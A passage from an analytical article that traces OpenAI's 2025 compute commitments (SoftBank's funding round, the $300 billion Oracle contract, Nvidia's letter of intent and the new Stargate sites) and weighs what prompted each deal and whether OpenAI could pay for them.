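Neither company published a price, so the agreement adds nothing to the count of commitments. Reuters reported that Google would rent chips from CoreWeave and resell the capacity to OpenAI. If so, adding up the sales of all three companies would count those chips twice.

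The agreement suggests that competition was not OpenAI's main concern, since it meant paying Google, its largest rival, and depending on it for a service that competes with Google's own chatbot. OpenAI probably accepted this because it needed the chips, although a wish to rely less on Microsoft would also explain it. The image surge may have helped to conclude the talks, but it can't have started them, because they had already been going on for months.

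### SoftBank's $40 billion

On March 31, the day of Altman's post about a million new users, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank. Axios called it the largest venture capital round ever. The round valued OpenAI at $300 billion including the new money, or $260 billion without it. SoftBank planned to invest up to $30 billion itself and find other investors for the remaining $10 billion, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025).

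OpenAI received the first $10 billion on April 15, including $7.5 billion from SoftBank, which expected to finance its part with loans from Mizuho and other banks. Fortune (2025) reported that the other $30 billion was due by the end of 2025, with $22.5 billion from SoftBank and $7.5 billion from its co-investors.

The full second installment depended on OpenAI changing its corporate structure. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its for-profit business, and investors held rights to a share of future profits instead of ordinary stock. SoftBank wanted OpenAI to rewrite the rules for dividing those profits, after which SoftBank's rights could convert into preferred shares of a new company. If OpenAI did not make this change by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, the second installment would fall from $30 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI could then seek the remaining $20 billion from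 other investors.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on December 26. The co-investors put in $11 billion instead of the planned $10 billion, so the round came to $41 billion, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### Whether the money or the plan came first

Entrepreneur reported that about $18 billion of the round was to go to Stargate, very close to the $19 billion that Altman had told colleagues in January OpenAI would contribute. The similar amounts suggest that OpenAI promised money it didn't have, then found an investor to cover most of it ten weeks later. SoftBank's explanation supports this interpretation. It described the investment as being in line with Stargate and called "massive computing power" essential to reaching AGI. It also said it wanted to share in the gains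 from OpenAI's growth.

Under this arrangement, SoftBank would pay for much of OpenAI's share of Stargate as well as its own. It was due to supply three quarters of the round, so it would provide about $13.5 billion of the $18 billion if every investor's money went to the same uses. With its own $19 billion, SoftBank would provide more than $32 billion of the $38 billion that the two companies were supposed to contribute, so Stargate depended on SoftBank more than their equal shares suggested.

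The round also left OpenAI with limited money for Stargate in 2025. SoftBank's last $22.5 billion, more than half of the total, arrived only at the end of December, and OpenAI needed much of the earlier money to cover its operating losses. If the restructuring had failed and OpenAI had found no other investors, the round would have shrunk to $20 billion, and Stargate's $18 billion would have taken nearly all of it. In the spring, SoftBank's promise mainly made OpenAI's plans more believable to suppliers and lenders.

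The CoreWeave rentals needed much less funding. OpenAI could cover the March contract's $2.1 billion a year from SoftBank's first installment alone. It signed that contract more than three weeks before the SoftBank agreement, but SoftBank had been planning an investment since at least February, and OpenAI was probably more comfortable signing because it expected the cash. However, SoftBank's announcement did not mention CoreWeave, and the size of the rental does not suggest that the companies based it on the funding.

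The surge in users didn't cause the SoftBank round either. News came out on March 26 that the deal was close, and SoftBank's board approved it on March 27 in Japan, about two days after the image generator launched. Negotiators must have settled most of the terms before anyone knew how popular the image generator would be.

SoftBank invested in OpenAI much faster than in the data centers. From April to June 2025, it put $7.5 billion into OpenAI but only about $650 million into an investment category that consisted mainly of Stargate. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, which would bring its total to $64.6 billion, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's own cash was more useful to Altman than cash in a joint venture because he could spend it with any supplier that had chips to rent.

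## June to September 2025: the Oracle contract

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI agreed to rent 4.5 gigawatts of data-center capacity from Oracle for more than $300 billion over about five years. It was the largest contract behind the $1.4 trillion that Altman cited in November. Details became public in stages between June 30 and September 23. In that period, OpenAI announced a striking result in mathematics and released GPT-5, and Meta published plans for very large data centers. These events all look like possible triggers if the contract is dated by its news coverage.

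### From an unnamed customer to $300 billion

Oracle gave the first sign of the contract in a regulatory filing on June 30, 2025. Chief executive Safra Catz wrote that the company had signed several large cloud agreements, including one that would bring in more than $30 billion a year starting in fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Oracle wins cloud contract expected to generate $30B+ in annual revenue* (2025). Oracle didn't name the customer. The agreement would bring in about three times as much each year as the $10.2 billion Oracle's entire cloud infrastructure business had earned in the year to May 2025.

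Within days, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to rent 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity from Oracle, and that this made up at least part of the $30 billion contract. *Oracle Will Build US Data Centres Supplying 4.5GW Compute for OpenAI’s Stargate* (Jackson, 2025) relayed the report on July 3. On July 22, OpenAI confirmed the capacity but did not give a price. According to its *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), the company now had over 5 gigawatts under development, enough to run more than 2 million chips, and expected to exceed its $500 billion pledge. Neowin's *OpenAI expands partnership with Oracle for 4.5 GW of additional data center* noted that OpenAI's announcement followed reports of trouble at Stargate. OpenAI may have timed the announcement to answer them.

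On September 9, Oracle (2025) reported that its backlog, the value of signed contracts for services it had yet to deliver, had risen from $138 billion to $455 billion in three months. The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported that most of the increase came from a contract with OpenAI worth $300 billion over five years from 2027 (cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*). Oracle's shares had their biggest one-day rise since 1992. On September 23, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank said in a joint statement that the contract was worth more than $300 billion.

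### When the companies signed

Oracle had almost certainly not signed the contract when it held a call with analysts on June 11. On the call, Catz described the business with OpenAI as "still small numbers in the scheme of everything else we're doing" (Investing.com, *Earnings call transcript*, 2025). She predicted that the backlog would more than double during the fiscal year, to over $276 billion. A $300 billion contract alone would have raised it to $438 billion. Ellison added that if Stargate turned out as advertised, Oracle had understated the growth of its backlog. Oracle had signed a contract for $30 billion a year by June 30, so the signing almost certainly came less than three weeks after the call.

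In their September statement, the partners said that OpenAI and Oracle entered the agreement in July, which conflicts with the June date. They may have used the month of the announcement. Or OpenAI may have signed twice, first for $30 billion a year and then for more. Catz credited the September backlog to "four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three different customers", so at least one customer must have signed more than one contract. Even if OpenAI did sign twice, Bloomberg's report shows that it had agreed to the full 4.5 gigawatts by the first days of July, so June remains the best date for the decision about capacity.

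Talks had started months before. On March 10, Ellison told analysts, "we do expect our first large Stargate contract fairly soon" (Gerut 2025, *Larry Ellison’s Oracle just reported $130 billion in future contracts*). Oracle's backlog at the time included nothing from Stargate. Ellison gave no size, and he may have had a much smaller contract in mind. Later events, such as ChatGPT's image generator overwhelming OpenAI's chips two weeks after his remark, could have made the contract bigger or sped it up, but they can't explain why OpenAI was already negotiating with Oracle.

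### What $60 billion a year buys

Spread evenly over five years, $300 billion is $60 billion a year, twice the figure in Oracle's June filing. The simplest explanation is that payments grow as Oracle opens more data centers, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) says. For example, annual payments of $30 billion, $45 billion, $60 billion, $75 billion and $90 billion add up to $300 billion.

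Oracle's forecast supports a gradual rise in OpenAI's payments. In September, Catz said she expected cloud infrastructure revenue of $18 billion in fiscal 2026, then $32 billion, $73 billion, $114 billion and $144 billion in the following four years. The $73 billion is for fiscal 2028, the first year of the OpenAI contract. If OpenAI paid $60 billion of that, only $13 billion would come from all other customers, less than the $18 billion Oracle expected from its cloud infrastructure customers in fiscal 2026. A first-year payment of $30 billion or a little more is far more plausible.

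For 4.5 gigawatts, the average is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. That is well above $8.5 billion, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site built with 2025 chips, but OpenAI was renting later, more expensive chips. If the yearly cost rises in proportion to the purchase price, a $50 billion site costs about $11 billion a year. The remaining $2 billion could be Oracle's profit, or its compensation for depending on a customer that loses money.

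OpenAI's spending under the Oracle contract is all rent, while the $500 billion Stargate pledge was a plan for investment. The comparable figure is the cost of building 4.5 gigawatts, which would be $225 billion at OpenAI's usual $50 billion per gigawatt.

The contract was much firmer than the January pledge. Catz described the contracts in Oracle's backlog as "noncancelable", but the partners described the capacity as "up to" 4.5 gigawatts, which leaves some room for less. By September 2026 the backlog had grown to $664 billion, according to Oracle (2026). That makes an outright cancellation of the OpenAI contract unlikely, though the companies could have changed its terms.

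### Revenue of $10 billion

On June 9, two days before Oracle's call, OpenAI said its annualized revenue had reached $10 billion, up from $5.5 billion the previous year (Paoli, 2025, *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’ of the $10 billion*). The figure covers ChatGPT subscriptions, business products and sales to developers. It excludes licensing income from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reaches $10B in annual recurring revenue as ChatGPT adoption accelerates* (2025).

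The contract committed OpenAI to average annual payments of six times its annualized revenue at signing. Even the first year's $30 billion was three times that revenue. *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’* (Nolan, 2025) described the contract as reviving fears of an AI bubble.

Of the possible triggers, revenue growth fits the timing best. OpenAI's executives could follow sales before the June announcement, and they saw revenue nearly double in about six months while they negotiated with Oracle.

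The size of the contract is harder to explain this way. An extra $4.5 billion of annualized revenue doesn't justify $60 billion a year of rent unless the growth continues for years. OpenAI expected it to, and was aiming for revenue of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $125 billion in 2029, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI doubles annual revenue to US$10b in six months*. Steady growth between those targets would be about 77 percent a year, which gives revenue of roughly $40 billion in 2027 and $71 billion in 2028. A flat payment of $60 billion a year would take 85 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2028. If payments were instead $30 billion in 2027 and $45 billion in 2028, they would take about two-thirds of revenue over the two years, before OpenAI paid Microsoft, CoreWeave or its staff.

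The contract would therefore stretch OpenAI's revenue even if the company met its targets and the payments started low. The contract looked affordable only because of the forecast, and the June figure merely suggested that the forecast was on track.

OpenAI's plans had also grown quickly. In 2024 Altman reportedly told investors that the company would probably need to spend $44 billion before it turned a profit in 2029. The Oracle contract costs more than that in an average year.

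### The mathematics olympiad

On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students. Contestants get six problems over two days and answer each with a proof that can run to several pages. The model worked under the same time limits, without internet access or other tools. It solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Google DeepMind's system got the same score as OpenAI's.

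A result like this could plausibly make a company want more computing power. The model thought for hours, compared with seconds for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and the team also ran computations in parallel. Sheryl Hsu, one of the team's three main researchers, said the extra thinking time "gave surprising gains". The model wasn't specialized for mathematics, so the same methods might work on other long, difficult tasks.

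The announcement came almost three weeks after Oracle's filing, so it can't have prompted the contract. The result's relevance therefore depends on how much OpenAI's staff knew in June. They would ordinarily know well before the public, but Noam Brown, another member of the team, wrote that this result was an exception and had come as "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI" (thread quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

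In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team said the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, around the beginning of 2025. The final push took only a couple of months. About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet a colleague that the model would win gold. The colleague thought there was "really no chance" but declined to bet against his own company. Hsu recalled that the model still had to improve quite a bit even a month or two before the contest.

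In mid-June, the researchers probably had encouraging evidence but no gold medal. They had seen progress on tasks where answers are hard to check, which earlier training methods had handled badly. Altman may have heard about this and become more comfortable with a large contract as a result, but nobody at OpenAI or Oracle has connected the research to the contract. It would also be odd to base a five-year rental on a research project that some colleagues still expected to fail.

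Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the olympiad told informed people little new, because Google's Deep Think had shown by May that medium-difficulty olympiad problems were within reach, and even models available in March seemed close. If that is right, OpenAI's executives didn't need their own team's result to expect rapid progress. I find this a more convincing explanation of what they believed in June than a secret breakthrough.

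### Meta's plans

On July 14, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would build several data centers of a gigawatt or more. The first, Prometheus, was due in 2026, and another, Hyperion, could grow to 5 gigawatts, slightly more than OpenAI was renting from Oracle. OpenAI's post of July 22 can look like a reply because it came only eight days later and involved a similar amount of capacity.

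The contract wasn't a response to Zuckerberg's announcement, though the post may have been. Oracle had disclosed the contract two weeks before the announcement, and Bloomberg had already reported that the customer was OpenAI and the capacity was 4.5 gigawatts.

General pressure from rivals is a more plausible influence. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend a combined $300 billion on data centers in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, about as much in one year as OpenAI promised Oracle over five. OpenAI could see much of that spending coming before June, so it gave the company a reason to plan large projects all year but does little to explain the choice of June. Epoch AI lists Prometheus at 676 megawatts in 2026, smaller than OpenAI's first Oracle site, Abilene, at 824.

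### Short supply and the Abilene site

Both companies attributed the contract to demand. In July, OpenAI wrote of its "continually expanding compute needs". In September, Ellison told analysts, "People are running out of inferencing capacity" (CRN Asia, *Oracle Q1 earnings*). Inferencing capacity is the computing power that runs finished models for users. The Journal reported that OpenAI wanted the Oracle capacity because shortages had slowed its work on new models.

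Ellison was selling that capacity, but Oracle's behavior suggests the shortage was real. In June, Catz said Oracle was still turning customers away or scheduling them for later. Ellison said an unnamed customer had ordered all the capacity Oracle had anywhere in the world.

Still, the contract could not help ChatGPT users in 2025, because the payments begin in 2027. One of the new sites, in Shackelford County, Texas, had no capacity running in April 2026 and was due for completion in late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The shortages of early 2025 may have contributed to the contract indirectly, by leading OpenAI to order further ahead based on a forecast of demand several years away.

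The Abilene site could help sooner. Oracle delivered the first racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips there in June, and by July 22 OpenAI was using them for early training and inference. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* gives 1.2 gigawatts as the planned capacity of the finished campus, though some reports in July wrongly gave it as the current capacity. Satellite images from September 26 suggest that two of the eight buildings were fully operational by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

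Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the chips at Abilene could draw 824 megawatts and the site had cost about $31 billion. That comes to $38 billion per gigawatt, well below OpenAI's figure of $50 billion. By then OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the campus to 2.1 gigawatts and moved that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the 900-megawatt site next door.

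Progress at Abilene probably made the larger contract easier to sign, because Oracle had shown that it could get a large site built and fill it with chips. But the first racks arrived in the same month as the contract, so OpenAI had very little experience of running the site when it agreed to rent nearly four times as much capacity.

### Oracle's willingness to borrow

SoftBank's slow progress in financing Stargate may explain the timing better. Through Oracle, OpenAI could get 4.5 gigawatts of capacity without first raising the money to build it. Developers construct the buildings and lease them to Oracle, Oracle buys the computers, and OpenAI pays as the capacity opens.

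The contract put much of the financial burden on Oracle, which had limited capacity to bear it. Oracle had spent $21.2 billion on capital projects in the year to May 2025, slightly more than its operations brought in. Its debt was 427 percent of its equity, compared with 32 percent at Microsoft, according to the Journal. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought Oracle could afford the risk because it could use the capacity for other customers if OpenAI failed to pay.

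Oracle also needed OpenAI to sign early. "We don't build unless we've got orders for our capacity to be built out," Catz said in June, according to CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings*. To get several gigawatts in 2027 and 2028, OpenAI had to commit in 2025, long before it could know whether its customers would pay for that capacity.

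## September 2025: the Nvidia letter of intent and five new Stargate sites

By July, OpenAI had found suppliers for about half of the 10 gigawatts it wanted for Stargate. Over two days in September, its stated plans more than tripled, to about 17 gigawatts. On September 22, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent covering at least 10 gigawatts. The next day, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five new Stargate sites, which brought Stargate to nearly 7 gigawatts. At OpenAI's usual price of $50 billion per gigawatt, the plans came to $850 billion. Most of that total came from the Nvidia letter, which did not oblige anyone to pay for anything.

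### What Nvidia offered

OpenAI (2025) said it would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, containing millions of GPUs. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, using Vera Rubin chips, the generation after those at Abilene.

The companies set a minimum for the capacity but only a maximum for Nvidia's investment. Nvidia "intends" to invest, and the two companies looked forward to finalizing the details "in the coming weeks". Newsio (2025) noted that they didn't disclose what each data center would cost or when the later ones would open. OpenAI called Nvidia a "preferred" rather than exclusive partner, so it could still buy chips elsewhere.

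### The money for one gigawatt

Datamation's *Nvidia and OpenAI Sign $100B Partnership for AI Ambitions* (2025) applied Huang's August estimate, $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, to the letter of intent. If Nvidia spread its $100 billion evenly, it would invest $10 billion per gigawatt.

| For one gigawatt | Lower cost | Higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips and systems | $35 billion | $35 billion |
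| Buildings, power, cooling and the rest | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Total cost | $50 billion | $60 billion |
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Money still to find | $40 billion | $50 billion |

Nvidia would receive $25 billion more than it invested, before the cost of making the chips, and would also own shares in OpenAI. For all 10 gigawatts, OpenAI and its other partners would have to provide $400 billion to $500 billion, close to the whole Stargate pledge.

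OpenAI had far less money than that. If the Nvidia sites worked like Abilene, a partner such as Oracle would pay for the computers and OpenAI would rent them. Rent on a $50 billion site would be about $11 billion a year, so Nvidia's $10 billion would cover a little less than the first year. OpenAI would have to pay for the later years with revenue or money from other investors.

The companies seem to have intended a more direct arrangement. At Abilene, Friar said Nvidia would "get paid for all those chips as those chips get deployed", according to Newsio. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December that OpenAI was still getting Nvidia's chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle but "does want to go direct" (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). Buying directly could save OpenAI from paying the cloud companies'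 profit margin, but those companies normally pay for the chips up front. Without them, either Nvidia would have to wait for its money or a lender would have to advance it.

The timing of Nvidia's investment was another difficulty. Nvidia planned to invest as each gigawatt came into use, but a developer has to pay for land, buildings and power equipment well before then. At that stage, Nvidia's promise could help only by making others more willing to lend.

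### Five sites

Oracle would develop three of the new sites: one in Shackelford County, Texas, one in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and one in the Midwest that OpenAI (2025) later said was in Wisconsin. They would supply capacity that OpenAI had already agreed that summer to rent from Oracle. SoftBank and OpenAI would develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. SoftBank had broken ground at Lordstown and expected to open it in 2026. The two sites could together reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months.

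The partners had been looking for sites since January and had reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states, so it is unlikely that any event in August or September led them to choose these five.

The partners' capacity figures don't quite add up. They said the three Oracle sites and a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene could deliver over 5.5 gigawatts. Adding SoftBank's 1.5 gigawatts gives over 7, before counting the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the original Abilene campus or anything from CoreWeave. Yet the partners gave "nearly 7 gigawatts" as the total for all of these. They may have included the original campus in the 5.5 gigawatts, or left the possible expansion out of the total.

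The cost is also unclear. The partners expected to invest over $400 billion in the next three years, or at least $57 billion per gigawatt. That is within Huang's range but above the $50 billion that OpenAI's executives usually quoted. This investment would leave less than $100 billion of the January pledge for the last 3 gigawatts or so, or about $33 billion each. Unless construction became much cheaper, Stargate would reach $500 billion well before it reached 10 gigawatts.

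### "Ahead of schedule"

The partners said they were on "a clear path to securing" the full pledge by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule. In August, SoftBank had conceded that Stargate was running late.

Both statements could be true because the partners had changed what they were measuring. In January they planned to invest $500 billion over four years. In September they counted the capacity for which they had found sites and developers, and most of the spending still lay ahead. Construction had made a modest start, with two of eight buildings at Abilene apparently in full operation.

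OpenAI later planned more than 10 gigawatts. By August 2026 it had added a campus of over a gigawatt in Michigan, a Georgia project with a contract for 3.2 gigawatts of power, and about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in southern Ohio, according to *Clearly, people hate data centers* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI leased the Ohio campus from SB Energy. Other reports put that campus at 10 gigawatts, probably because they counted the power for the whole site. Sachin Katti, who oversees OpenAI's compute, said of its purchases, "If anything, we should have bought a lot more."

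### How much of the 17 gigawatts was new

The 17-gigawatt total combines 10 gigawatts from the Nvidia letter with 7 from Stargate. OpenAI had already reported over 5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity in July, so the two September announcements added less than 12. The Nvidia letter accounts for 10 of those, and SoftBank's two sites account for most of the rest.

The two plans may also overlap. Stargate's new sites would need chips, and Nvidia was the obvious supplier. At Abilene, Altman said the Nvidia deal "really helps projects like this" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*). If Nvidia's 10 gigawatts included the chips for Stargate, the combined plans would be closer to 10 gigawatts than 17. But OpenAI wrote that the Nvidia partnership "complements" its work with the Stargate partners, and Kress distinguished the chips OpenAI was getting through Oracle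 and Microsoft from those in the letter. Adding the two plans together is therefore probably fair, as long as the total is treated as a statement of intent.

It was not clear where the electricity would come from. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, noted that 17 gigawatts is about a fifth of what the Texas grid typically carries. Altman favored nuclear power, but Chien expected less than a gigawatt of new nuclear capacity in the United States before 2030. Fengqi You, who studies energy systems at Cornell, said that in the short term "there's just not that much spare capacity" of any kind. Both spoke to Roytburg (2025) for *Sam Altman’s AI empire will devour as much power as New York*. Their doubts about how quickly OpenAI could carry out its plans are another reason to treat 17 gigawatts as a target.

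### GPT-5 and the trillions

Altman had decided to go far beyond $500 billion before either announcement. At a dinner in mid-August, he told reporters to expect "trillions of dollars" of spending on data centers, and according to Insurance Journal, he had in mind much more than Stargate. Nvidia and OpenAI announced their letter more than five weeks later. They may already have been negotiating in August, so Altman could have been thinking partly of that deal. But he had been thinking on this scale since at least early 2024, when he held talks about raising trillions for chip factories.

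OpenAI had released GPT-5 about a week before the dinner. Many users disliked the new model's colder manner and missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT but brought back within days. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," Altman said at the dinner, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025).

OpenAI's compute plans more than tripled within seven weeks of GPT-5's release, despite the model's poor reception. This is only weak evidence that improved capability didn't trigger the expansion, since the loudest complaints were about GPT-5's personality and not its ability. Still, GPT-5 was not a big enough leap to justify another 10 gigawatts by itself.

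Altman's claim that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them would be stronger evidence. These may have included the experimental model that reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad in July. If a model like that needs hours of computing per task, OpenAI would need far more chips to sell it widely. But Altman gave no details of the models or how much capacity they required. His claim can explain why OpenAI's executives were confident after a poor launch, but not why they settled on 10 gigawatts.

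### ChatGPT's growth

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by then, up from 500 million at the end of March. At Abilene, Altman said ChatGPT usage had grown tenfold in 18 months and that the planned sites would "not be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT".

The plans are not absurdly large given those figures. OpenAI's compute was roughly tripling each year and would reach nearly 2 gigawatts in 2025. Seventeen gigawatts is about nine times as much, so if usage kept growing at the same rate and each request needed the same computing power, OpenAI would need that capacity within about 18 months.

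Usage was unlikely to keep growing that fast, though. Another tenfold rise in users would take ChatGPT to 7 billion people, most of the world's population, so most further growth would have to come from people using it more heavily. Newer chips would also handle more requests per gigawatt. The tenfold figure is Altman's, and he didn't specify whether he meant messages, users or something else.

Demand also explains the timing only loosely, because OpenAI was ordering capacity for customers it expected to have, as it had with the Oracle contract. The first gigawatt of Nvidia systems was at least nine months away, and most of the rest was years away. Friar said that sites then breaking ground would add capacity in 2026, "but then it's about what gets built for 2027, 2028, and 2029".

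No rival's announcement in September stands out as the reason for the Nvidia letter, though rivals were building on a similar scale. Goldman noted that Microsoft and Meta had recently unveiled multi-gigawatt projects in Wisconsin and Louisiana. Altman's message to staff that month about competing with "better-resourced companies" shows that he was thinking about this, but OpenAI had been short of compute compared with those companies all year.

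### Paying for chips as revenue comes in

OpenAI's need for money explains the letter better than any other trigger. Goldman reports that Altman considered the financing more significant than the new sites. He said OpenAI could "pay as we go", much as customers do with cloud services, instead of buying chips up front. Chips make up a huge share of the building cost, he said, but they earn revenue over many months.

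OpenAI needed such an arrangement because it was losing money and the largest part of SoftBank's investment would not arrive until December. The Nvidia letter may have been the new kind of financial instrument that Altman had mentioned in August, or an early version of it.

OpenAI's need for financing explains the letter's form and timing better than it explains its size. At $50 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's money would cover only a fifth of the cost, and no lender had offered the rest. OpenAI seems to have picked a very large amount of capacity first and then looked for ways to pay for it. Nvidia had reason to agree because the letter helped tie a major customer to its next generation of chips.

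### The charge of circular financing

Critics called the arrangement circular. Bryn Talkington of Requisite Capital Management told CNBC that OpenAI would hand the $100 billion it received straight back to Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Nvidia's $100B AI plan*. Other critics made the same complaint about Oracle and SoftBank, which were investing in OpenAI's projects and also expected income from them.

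One worry is that Nvidia could make demand for its chips look stronger than it is by giving customers the money to buy them. Another is that if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a large customer and the value of its investment at the same time.

Huang's figures only partly support the first worry. Nvidia would invest $10 billion for every $35 billion of chips, so at most 29 percent of those sales would be paid for with its own money. OpenAI and its partners would have to find the other $25 billion elsewhere. The investment works more like a large discount that Nvidia gives in exchange for shares. CoreWeave had given OpenAI a similar inducement in March, in shares worth about 3 percent of their contract, and AMD offered one in October with its share warrants. A 29 percent discount could easily lead OpenAI to order more chips than it would at full price, so investors were right to ask how much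 of the demand was real.

Friar answered that the whole industry was working together to meet a historic rise in the need for compute, and that past technology booms had required similar cooperation. This explains why suppliers might help a customer, but they would do the same if they were all mistaken about demand. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang defended the investment by saying that OpenAI was "likely going to be the next multi-trillion-dollar hyperscaler", meaning an operator of data centers on the largest scale. If he was right, Nvidia would profit from its OpenAI shares as well as its chips, though he also had the most to gain from others believing him.

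The dispute is about whether people and businesses outside the industry will eventually pay enough for AI. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion in June, less than the yearly cost of one $50 billion site. On those figures, the critics had the better case in 2025, although revenue was growing quickly.

The same concern arose over a deal with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In November, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which would spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. After that deal, the analyst Daniel Newman told Fortune (2025) that investors were asking, "Is this demand real?" Nvidia spent more than $70 billion in cash on corporate deals in its fiscal year to January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026).

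### Altman's answer at Abilene

OpenAI and Oracle invited journalists to Abilene on September 23, partly to answer doubts about Stargate's progress. The visitors saw halls holding tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, and 6,400 people were working at the site.

Altman acknowledged concerns about a bubble. "People are worried. I totally get that," he told CNBC. "We are growing faster than any business I've ever heard of before." He expected some investors to lose a lot of money, but said that companies also suffer when they invest too little and run out of capacity. He was confident that the technology's long-term value to society would be "gigantic". In August, he had agreed that investors were overexcited about AI and compared the mood to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, which he said had also formed around a real technology.

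This is a reasonable answer to doubts about AI's importance, but it does little to show that OpenAI can pay. Many of the companies that built the internet's early networks went bankrupt even though the internet became enormously valuable. OpenAI's partners were taking on much of the risk. "Folks like Oracle are putting their balance sheets to work," Friar said at the same event. If demand arrived even a few years later than Altman expected, Oracle and its lenders could lose heavily despite the technology's eventual success.

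### From $100 billion to $30 billion

The companies did not finalize the letter within weeks. In a quarterly filing on November 19, Nvidia warned investors that there was "no assurance" it would reach a definitive agreement with OpenAI. Kress said on December 2 that the companies still had not completed one, and that Nvidia's forecast of about $500 billion in sales of its newest systems for 2025 and 2026 did not depend on the deal.

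On January 30, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled after some people at Nvidia expressed doubts. It also reported that Huang had privately criticized a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business approach and worried about its competition (relayed in Wu, 2026, *Nvidia CEO signals investment in OpenAI round may be largest yet*). Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense" but said Nvidia's next investment would not approach $100 billion. A day later, he said the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount and Nvidia would decide "one step at a time".

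Huang was legally correct, since the letter had never obliged Nvidia to invest. But Nvidia's shares had risen about 4 percent on the day it was announced, so investors had clearly treated the letter as worth something.

In its annual report on February 25, Nvidia still described itself as "finalizing an investment and partnership agreement with OpenAI", according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). On February 27, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion as part of a $110 billion funding round with Amazon and SoftBank. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia would get about 3.6 percent of OpenAI for its $30 billion.

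OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) also mentions 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's systems, with 3 for running models and 2 for training them on Vera Rubin. OpenAI did not explicitly say that this arrangement replaced the September letter, but Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) treats the $30 billion as what remained of the original plan. Nvidia was investing less than a third of the amount in the letter, alongside half the capacity. OpenAI's announcement did not tie the investment to the opening of each gigawatt. The hardware stayed close to schedule. Tech Times reported in June that Vera Rubin chips were in production and would ship to OpenAI that fall.

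In August 2026, Nvidia took on a different kind of risk for OpenAI by guaranteeing up to $105 billion of obligations connected with the Ohio campus, after considering a guarantee of about $250 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover certain lease and power payments and support the value of parts of the finished site. The guarantee helps SB Energy borrow to build the campus, and in return Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the campus's first phase.

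Critics again complained of circular financing. Huang replied that Nvidia was securing sites that would last through many generations of its chips. The guarantee addressed the main gap in the 2025 letter, in which Nvidia had offered OpenAI money as each gigawatt of capacity opened but had done little to help anyone finance construction.

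## October 2025: the AMD and Broadcom chip agreements

On October 6, 2025, two weeks after announcing the Nvidia letter, OpenAI announced a deal for 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, which sells the main alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. On October 13 it added 10 gigawatts of chips that it would design itself and develop with Broadcom, another Nvidia competitor. Including the Nvidia letter, OpenAI now had plans for 26 gigawatts of chips but had promised to buy only one gigawatt. The planned total was more than 13 times the compute it would have at the end of the year.

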